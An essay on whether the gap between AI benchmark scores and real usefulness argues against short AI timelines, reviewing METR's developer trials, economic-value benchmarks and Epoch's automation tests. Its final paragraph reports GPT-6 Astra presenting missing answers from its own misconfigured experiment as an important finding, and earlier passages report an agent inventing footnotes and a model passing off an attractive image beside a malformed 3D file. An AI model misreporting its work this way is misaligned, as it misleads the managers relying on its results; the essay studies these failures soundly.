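# The gap between AI benchmark scores and real-world usefulness as an argument against short AI timelines

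## How benchmark scores become forecasts, and where the inference can fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GPQA, for example, released at the end of 2023, consists of graduate-level science questions whose answers can't be found with a web search. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) counted it as clearly saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Many other science, mathematics and coding tests have also become saturated.

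Many forecasts that transformative AI is near rely on rising benchmark scores. People with short timelines expect AI that can automate AI research, or most intellectual work, within a few years. Critics reply that the systems are less useful in real work than their scores suggest. Epoch AI, a research institute that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, calls this the benchmark-reality gap; a plainer name is the usefulness gap. If the gap is large and lasts, dates forecast from benchmark scores will be too early.

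### From scores to dates

Many of these forecasts rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the horizon mainly from software tasks. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, reviews the results. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR estimated that the horizon doubles in about seven months, or in as little as three if only models released after 2024 are counted.

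Barak uses a doubling time of six months for simplicity, so the horizon quadruples every year. Starting from GPT-5, that gives about nine hours after one year and about 37 hours, most of a working week, after two. The starting figure is now old, and by August 2026 Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described METR's measure as saturated too.

A forecast of this kind has five steps:

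1. Benchmark scores rise on a steady trend.
2. The trend reflects growing ability.
3. Ability on benchmark tasks carries over to real work.
4. Real work includes AI research, or most jobs, so enough ability will automate them.
5. Extending the trend to that point gives a date only a few years off.

An *AI 2027* co-author gave a short version of the argument in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website. The co-author of that 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress cited the growth in time horizons and expected a superhuman coder by about early 2028. Such a coder would speed up work on better algorithms, leading to fully automated AI research, which would speed up progress further.

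People have objected to nearly every step. A rise from 40% to 60% on a set of varied questions does not measure a definite quantity of anything, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends treating such scores as rough rankings. The time horizon avoids this problem because hours of human work have meaning outside the test. The trend also depends on inputs that have grown exponentially, such as computing power and research staff, and Barak points out that this growth cannot continue forever.

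The usefulness gap concerns the third step, from benchmark tasks to real work. This step depends on construct validity, a term that Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* borrows from social science for the degree to which a test gives evidence about what it is supposed to measure.

### Three versions of the gap

In the mildest version, real usefulness is lower than the scores suggest by a constant factor. Barak uses the term "messiness tax" for the performance a model loses when it moves from clean test tasks to real ones. He is sure that this loss exists, and thinks it may well be a fixed multiplier *c*, smaller than 1, on the length of task models can handle. If a model has a horizon of *H* hours on the tests, its horizon on real work is *c* × *H*. Both horizons double at the same pace, so the real one reaches any given length a fixed number of months after the tested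 one. If *c* is one half, the delay is one doubling time. A forecaster who accepts this version keeps the trend and makes every date later by the same amount.

Real usefulness might instead grow more slowly than scores do. The gap would then widen every year and delay distant milestones more than near ones, slightly for a milestone one doubling away and possibly by years for one ten doublings away. Adjusting a forecast by today's gap would therefore correct it too little, even if the gap were measured carefully. Barak was not convinced of this version in late 2025, but he called the question open because field experiments were few and their results were mixed.

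The most serious problem for a trend-based forecast would be an ability that jobs require but benchmarks don't measure. Scores could then reach the ceiling while the number of jobs that AI can take over barely changes. The date when AI could do those jobs would depend on when someone develops the missing ability, which can't be predicted from a benchmark trend. That date could still be soon. If the breakthrough came next year, usefulness would jump, because AI would already have the other abilities the jobs require.

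### Why scores and usefulness come apart

The simplest explanation for the gap is that people build benchmarks out of tasks that are easy to grade. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to searching under a streetlight. Developers want to run an evaluation quickly, automatically and often, so they choose clean tasks with a definite end. The bar exam is the standard example. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this is very little evidence of its ability to practise law. The exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills that a standardised, computer-run test can hardly measure.

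Ho also tested AI on work that is harder to check automatically, by trying to hand over three of his own tasks. For one of them, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of survey results, asked for a newsletter article, and sent back around forty comments over two rounds. The revised draft had its graphs and links, which an automatic check can confirm, but it was stilted, inaccurate in many places and full of unexplained terms. Ho judged that it would be better to start from scratch. He estimated a 50% chance that AI would succeed at this task by late 2028 or early 2029.

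Benchmark tasks also tend to be self-contained. The instructions and files supply everything needed, and there are no colleagues, history or unstated standards to take into account. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, stressed this in 2026 on the Epoch AI podcast when discussing GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks. He repeated an analogy from Florian Brand, who had worked with him on a review of such tests, that self-contained office tasks resemble bug fixes in software. AI got good at bug fixes, and programmers now spend much more of their day delegating and less writing code, but the profession did not disappear. Epoch's polling is consistent with this. As of August 2026, people who used AI at work still mostly used it for part of a task.

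A third cause is how benchmark builders set the difficulty. A new test is of little use if current models already pass it, so builders look for what those models get wrong. This was easy a decade ago, when language models were so weak that few researchers thought of them as doing economically useful tasks, and cheap, simple proxies seemed good enough. An extreme case is asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which is hard for a certain generation of models but of no use to an employer. Progress on a test like this shows that new models beat old ones, but not how they compare with a human worker, which the test's makers may never have examined. GPQA is better in this respect because its makers had experts try one another's questions.

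Developers may also aim their training at the tests. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed how a model can do so well on hard evaluations and still fail to fix a bug. He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

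One of Sutskever's answers concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its behaviour based on how the results are graded. He thinks that researchers who want good scores at launch take inspiration from the evaluations when they choose those tasks, probably without meaning to. He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and does very well. He thinks the second will probably have the better career, and that models resemble the first because they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

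If Sutskever is right, each gain in score brings a smaller gain in usefulness than it appears to, and real ability could grow more slowly than the trend in scores. Merging many tests into one scale doesn't remove the problem. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* merges tests this way and acknowledges that the scale inherits most of their limitations. But newer evidence suggests that models generalise better than Sutskever thought. Burnham reported in August 2026 that they had improved on puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on, and that they rebuilt software nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. He was less sure about work that is hard to verify.

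Unreliability is easier to measure. At a 50% success rate, half of the attempts fail, and someone has to identify the failures. When METR required an 80% success rate instead, GPT-5's time horizon fell from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 26 minutes, about a fifth as long. The doubling time stayed roughly the same, so this part of the gap looks like a constant factor.

Even a fairly rare error can do a lot of damage if it comes at the wrong moment. Ho asked an agent, a model that operates software by itself, to move an article onto a publishing site. The agent made up the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. An agent like that needs a person watching it, which uses up much of the time it was meant to save. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure reliability separately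 from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

The last cause is that models fail to learn on the job, and this kind of learning is the best candidate for an ability that benchmark scores miss altogether. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, made this argument in June 2025. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools to clean up transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. He was more bothered that they didn't improve. A human editor gets better over months by remembering what works, but a model loses whatever it picked up when the session ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which wouldn't work however good the notes were.

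Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work by 2032. These dates are late only compared with those of the people he was arguing with. He also expected the value of models to rise sharply once they could learn this way, because every copy could share what the others had learned.

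Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied below the essay that he also expected drastic change around 2032, but he disagreed with Patel about what holds the models back. He thought some ordinary extra training would probably make them good at Patel's podcast tasks, and that in most useful work the obstacle was something else, such as getting confused partway through a long task. He also guessed that AI research would be fully automated before any AI learned from experience as efficiently as the best humans. If he is right, employers will notice that models lack this ability, but the lack will do little to delay the automation of AI research, which is the event short-timelines forecasts are mostly about.

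*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that developers were paying to train models on one piece of office software after another. Patel argued that this effort is wasted if models will soon learn such things for themselves, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't. One reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that models might learn how to learn by practising in enough different environments. The evidence so far favours Patel. In Epoch's EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a long strategy board game, Burnham found as of August 2026 that they played decently from the start and improved little, if at all, with repetition.

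### What a high score was ever evidence for

Burnham doubts that the gap reflects badly on benchmarks, and he debated this on the podcast with his colleague Tom Adamczewski, who builds them. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy and society than occurred when models reached about 50%. He accepts that he was naive, but he thinks the error is systematic: people design a test to capture some broad ability, models come to do well on it, and they prove less useful than expected. Long, complicated real work may be very hard to capture in a benchmark.

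Burnham replied that a score shows only that the model can do tasks like those in the test. A model that does well on GPQA can solve self-contained, graduate-level science problems, but GPQA cannot measure how much this helps a working scientist. This is sound advice, though a forecaster who followed it strictly would have little to base a forecast on, because going from test tasks to real work requires the kind of generalisation Burnham warns about.

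His second argument supports the other side. He said AI's impact has been large, citing the enormous resources society has put into building more of it and the meaningful growth in revenue from ordinary customers. Coding agents are useful even on work that looks unlike any published benchmark. The investment mostly reflects what people expect AI to become, but the revenue and the coding agents are evidence of present use, and they make it hard to argue that scores are no longer related to usefulness at all.

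The two also disagreed about the Winograd schemas, an older test in which a model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Adamczewski thought AI would have had little impact if it had stopped improving at the level needed to pass the test. Burnham thought that if progress had stopped at the level of GPT-4, AI would still have been the technology of the decade, and society would have had many years of work finding uses for it.

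Narayanan and Kapoor would expect those years of work in any case. Their objection to short timelines doesn't depend on a usefulness gap in the models. In a guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they predict slow change even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, because many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. Companies have to build products, workers have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this. In May 2026 they readily granted that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

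This is a strong argument against a forecast that most jobs will vanish by a given year. It is weaker against a forecast that AI will automate AI research, which could happen inside a few companies that already use their own models, without wider adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that bottlenecks outside the technology would still hold back the building and deployment of powerful systems. They acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning it builds better versions of itself.

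## Measuring the gap in software work

AI research involves a lot of programming, so evidence from software work is directly relevant to forecasts that AI will soon automate that research. Much of this evidence comes from METR, which has tried to measure uplift, the change in a person's speed or output caused by access to AI.

### The 2025 trial

Earlier experiments had found large gains, but often on artificial tasks. In one, programmers with AI were 56% faster at building a very basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial, which used real work instead.

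The 16 participants, all experienced open-source developers, each listed real jobs from a project they already contributed to, such as bugs to fix and features to add. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each job, whether they could use AI. Because they listed the jobs first, longer code or work split into smaller pieces couldn't be mistaken for greater output.

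Between February and June 2025 the developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. AI was allowed on 136 of them and not on the other 110. The developers knew the code very well, having worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool and mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

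The developers forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists forecasting an average reduction of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists forecasting 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how AI affected the time a task took. That error is a serious problem for any estimate of uplift that relies on asking people how much faster they have become.

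Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew the code well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
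- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The trial was too small to test the explanations separately, so this list is only suggestive. Waiting for the AI probably doesn't explain much of the slowdown, since it took only 4% of the developers' time. Unfamiliarity with Cursor doesn't seem to explain much either, since developers who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as the others.

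One participant, the sole active maintainer of a million-line project that imitates a web browser, did 19 of the tasks over about a month of weekends. The AI agent kept ignoring conventions that were obvious from neighbouring files, so the maintainer had to check its work constantly. On repetitive jobs, the maintainer sometimes found a prompt that produced three or four good tests in a row, but then the agent would go wrong and they had to restart the session. The maintainer found prompting the agent more fun than writing similar tests by hand, but didn't think it was faster. The work felt easier, which may be part of why developers misjudged the effect.

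Becker and colleagues thought their result was consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they didn't conclude that it slows down programmers in general. They also expected that better models, or better use of existing ones, could speed up even the developers they studied.

### How a capable tool can slow people down

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Asking an AI to do it and reviewing the result takes 20 minutes. If the output is usable, the job is finished. If not, the developer throws it away and does the task by hand after all. With *p* as the chance that the output is usable, the expected time in minutes is

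20 + 60(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.2 the expected time is 68 minutes, so the developer loses time on average. The break-even point is *p* = 1/3, so a tool that could do a third of a programmer's hour-long jobs unaided would be remarkable technology but would save no time in this example. At *p* = 0.9 the expected time falls to 26 minutes.

The break-even point also depends on the person, because it equals the time spent on prompting and review divided by the time the task takes by hand. Someone new to the code might need 120 minutes for the same job, and would break even at a one-in-six chance of success. At *p* = 0.2, the newcomer would save four minutes by using the tool, while the expert would lose eight. This fits METR's finding that familiarity with the code made the slowdown worse.

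The example also suggests why a result like METR's can go out of date quickly. Reviewing output takes the same time whether it is good or bad, so a modest rise in reliability can be enough for a tool that was slowing developers down to start saving them time.

### Passing the tests and being usable

METR still had to explain why the developers slowed down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, and many tasks in the trial were about that long. With *p* = 0.5, the example gives 50 minutes, which would be a speedup.

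METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, examines whether the way benchmarks grade work explains the gap. Most coding benchmarks use algorithmic scoring, an automatic check such as whether the code passes its tests. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the work could be used as it stands. METR gave 18 real tasks from two of the projects in the trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored the results both ways. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

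The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none fit to merge into the project. The table gives the share of submissions with each defect.

| Defect | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
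| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four submissions is a very small sample, but the two columns look similar apart from the first row. Passing the tests was a poor indicator of whether the rest of the work was done properly.

This partly explains the puzzle. A 38% success rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is about what we would expect from a model with a one-hour horizon, so the real tasks were no harder than the benchmark's when METR graded them the same way. The difference came from the standard the work had to meet. In the invented example, *p* = 0.38 gives 57 minutes, a slight gain, while *p* = 0 gives 80, so a forecaster who took *p* from the tests would have predicted a time saving instead of a loss.

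The example is too harsh in one respect, because developers can repair a flawed result instead of discarding it. METR estimated, very roughly, that submissions that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. So the agent's work had some value, though a developer would also have had to find the faults before fixing them.

METR's staff had judged those submissions themselves and tested only one model. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

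Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the original problem.

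The evidence that this gap is growing is weak. Growth would matter for forecasts because it would suggest that usefulness improves more slowly than benchmark results. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no widening.

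METR doesn't treat the rejections as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. Automatic tests can also err in the other direction. OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular change may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for such cases in a small sample and found one among 27 issues, so the errors in this benchmark mostly raised the models' scores.

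### What happened when METR repeated the trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code, which can do much longer tasks on their own.

In the raw estimates that METR (2026) published in February, AI changed task times by an estimated −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new developers (interval −15% to +9%), where negative figures mean faster work. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out no effect. But the central estimate for the returning developers had moved from a 19% slowdown to an 18% reduction in time.

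Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers refused to take part rather than do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

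Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI cuts the time a developer needs by 5% on two-thirds of their tasks and by 50% on the other third. If the tasks are equally long, AI cuts the total time by 20%. But if the developer keeps the tasks with the 50% cut out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a cut of only 5%.

METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse by putting off more of the people who disliked working without AI. Timing also became harder, because developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, often couldn't say how long a task had taken them. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

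METR thinks the estimates probably understate the true speedup, and the direction of the main biases supports this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that newer models materially speed developers up. The second trial can't establish how large the speedup is.

The 2025 result therefore can't support a claim that AI slows programmers down in late 2026, and it was never evidence about programmers on small or unfamiliar projects. It does still show that a model with a one-hour time horizon can fail to save experts any time on jobs of about that length. It also shows that experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a good reason to be careful with the evidence that has replaced the trials.

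### Estimating uplift without a control group

One substitute is to estimate, from records of work done with AI, how long the same work would have taken without it. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from January 2026, produced by seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 times as long without AI for one person to about 13 times for another.

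METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, because people choose AI for the tasks it is good at and their days include other work. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an uplift of 2.5. People also use AI for things they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand, and the time saved on those is worth less than the estimates imply. For one person whose work METR checked, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates for engineers working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

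The person with the largest time savings ran more than two agents at a time on average. The 2025 trial hardly tested this way of working, so it may have missed a real source of uplift. But the extra agents may have mostly done less valuable work.

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate for the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, but METR's first trial, which was under way then, measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the mismatch doesn't prove the survey wrong, but it gives some reason to doubt it.

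METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have learned from the trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have learned to give low answers. METR also examined seven people who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Company data avoid the problem of self-reports but have other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what this might mean for a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up the other half. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then raises total output by a factor of the square root of eight,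 or about 2.8.

The model treats the new code as equal to the old. Kwa also considers the possibility that AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a figure he took from METR's first trial and calls sketchy. In that case, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the uplift is around two. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even an uplift of 2.8 would not make AI research 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Using Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much each matters, Kwa finds that research overall would be about 1.8 times as fast.

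More code doesn't always mean more finished software either. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, the obstacle was review, which took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. In the invented example, the developer who used the AI also did the 20 minutes of review. In a firm, a colleague does much of that work, so timing only the person who writes the code would overstate what the firm gains.

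METR has also looked for an experiment that developers won't refuse to join. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This is good evidence that a newer model can be much more useful on a research task, not just better at tests. But the pilot covers a single task with a clear measure of success, and it can't show how either group would have compared with people working without AI.

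The later study most relevant to short-timelines forecasts is METR's review of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

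If the estimate is about right, AI was already useful enough in 2026 to speed up its own development, which might seem impossible if the usefulness gap were large. But METR measured the faster progress mainly on well-defined tasks with clear answers, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to messier work.

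## Measuring the gap in office work and the wider economy

Programming is easier to test automatically than most work, so the gap could be larger in a law firm or a design studio. Three benchmarks released since September 2025 are meant to measure this gap using the kind of work people are paid to do: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents.

### Three benchmarks of paid work

For GDPval, OpenAI chose the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. Most of the tasks involve research and writing. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client from a pricing spreadsheet. Other experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie.

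The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Evaluators must be able to see or hear the result, so the projects lean towards design, video and 3D models. For one project, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The benchmark's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's.

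Mercor, which has a network of professionals who write tests for AI, built the APEX-Agents benchmark to test AI on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, the 480 tasks are set in 33 simulated workplaces with an average of more than 160 files each, many of them irrelevant to the task. An AI model grades the answers against a rubric, a list of points that a correct answer must contain.

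The human times and February scores in the table come from a review of all three, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Real freelance projects | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | Evaluators compare AI and human work | AI model applies a rubric |
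| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |
| Later top score | 1861 Elo, a different scale | 41.3% (November) | 82.4% (autumn), possibly a different measure |

Only the Remote Labor Index has clearly kept the same measure throughout. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reported that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the other leading models it compared (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). That is about four doublings in a little over a year. The score can double only once more before it nears the maximum, so it can't keep doubling. Still, anyone who took the original 2.5% as a sign that AI was many years from doing the kind of projects in the index would have been badly wrong.

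In February's GDPval results, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's 60% of the time and called a tie another 14%, for a score of 74%. A later version by the testing company Artificial Analysis compares models with one another and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter issue from mid-2026, reports a rating of 1861 for Opus 5, more than 100 points above Fable 5. Under the standard Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons with the other model, but it doesn't measure how often either model matches a professional.

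The APEX-Agents figures may not be comparable either. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 82.4%, but the company uses two measures. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* defines the mean score as the average share of rubric points a model meets, and Pass@1 as the share of tasks on which it meets every point in a single attempt. A model can have a high mean score and still finish few tasks, so the rise from 30% may be partly due to a change of measure.

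Mercor (2026) ran each task in a revised version of the test four times and found many that a model solved at least once but not every time. A model would make sense of a messy set of messages in one run, then fail to look for the figures it needed in another. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of tasks in all four runs.

### How the test setup affects the score

Brand and Burnham warned in February that poor test setups may have made the models look less capable than they were. In the first Remote Labor Index runs, models had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and little of the relevant software was installed. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that the models used, so they had to use a weaker substitute. On APEX-Agents, models had to manage 79 tools, many of which were wrappers around ordinary Python tools that the models could probably already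 use.

The Center for AI Safety gave the models it tested in July up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a graphics processor. A second AI agent criticised each result and sent it back for revision. Some of the rise in scores since February may come from these changes. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since scores under the new setup ranged from 6.3% for GPT-5.5 to 15.8% for Fable 5. An earlier upgrade to the setup, which added software and time, had left the top score at about 4%.

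Grading can also err by scoring models too high. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge until it agreed with human evaluators on older models, but it then gave two newer models scores two to three times too high. In one case, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model. Catching the flaw requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, and AI judges are weak at operating the software needed to do that. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI grading is safer for comparing models than for estimating how much of a job they can do.

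The July results also raise a problem for forecasts based on time horizons. These forecasts assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate did not fall as the time a person would need rose. Models failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. A time horizon measured on software therefore can't simply be applied to remote work in general. An AI with a one-month horizon in programming might still fail at a half-hour job in another field.

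### Tasks and jobs

Brand and Burnham think top scores on all three benchmarks would show that AI can take over isolated tasks, not whole jobs, even if the setups and graders were perfect. Each task begins with one fixed set of instructions and ends with one delivery. The tasks don't require asking the client what they meant, showing them a draft or remembering a company policy from last year. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the task needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, which probably makes it more realistic.

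Brand and Burnham still expect benchmark progress to track real usefulness, and they expect office workers who delegate such tasks to spend more of their time checking the results.

Scores depend as much on which tasks are chosen as on how they are packaged. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, released GDPx, a benchmark that aimed for tasks the best models usually fail. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a top score of 12%, and nearly every model scored exactly zero on finance and law. APEX-Agents covers much the same professions and has a top score of 82.4%. Neither score estimates the share of a lawyer's or banker's work that AI can do, because that would require a representative sample of the work, and both benchmarks were designed to be hard. Mercor's reviewers used AI to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder.

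Benchmarks also leave out much of the work done in the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in the US government's list of occupations, or about 5%. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, by Zora Z. Wang and colleagues, counts only work done on a computer and is less strict about what counts as coverage. It finds that GDPval touches 47.8% of such activities, the most of any of the 43 benchmarks examined. Management had 676 test examples and computing and mathematics had 8,622, although total US pay for managers is more than twice the total for computing and mathematics workers.

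### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on its own work. After Anson Ho's trial with three of his tasks, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

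In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged AI models' work by the standards Epoch sets for its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October 2026, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to learn from, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

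A more worrying failure came in a pilot experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and spotting the mistake takes the expertise to design such an experiment.

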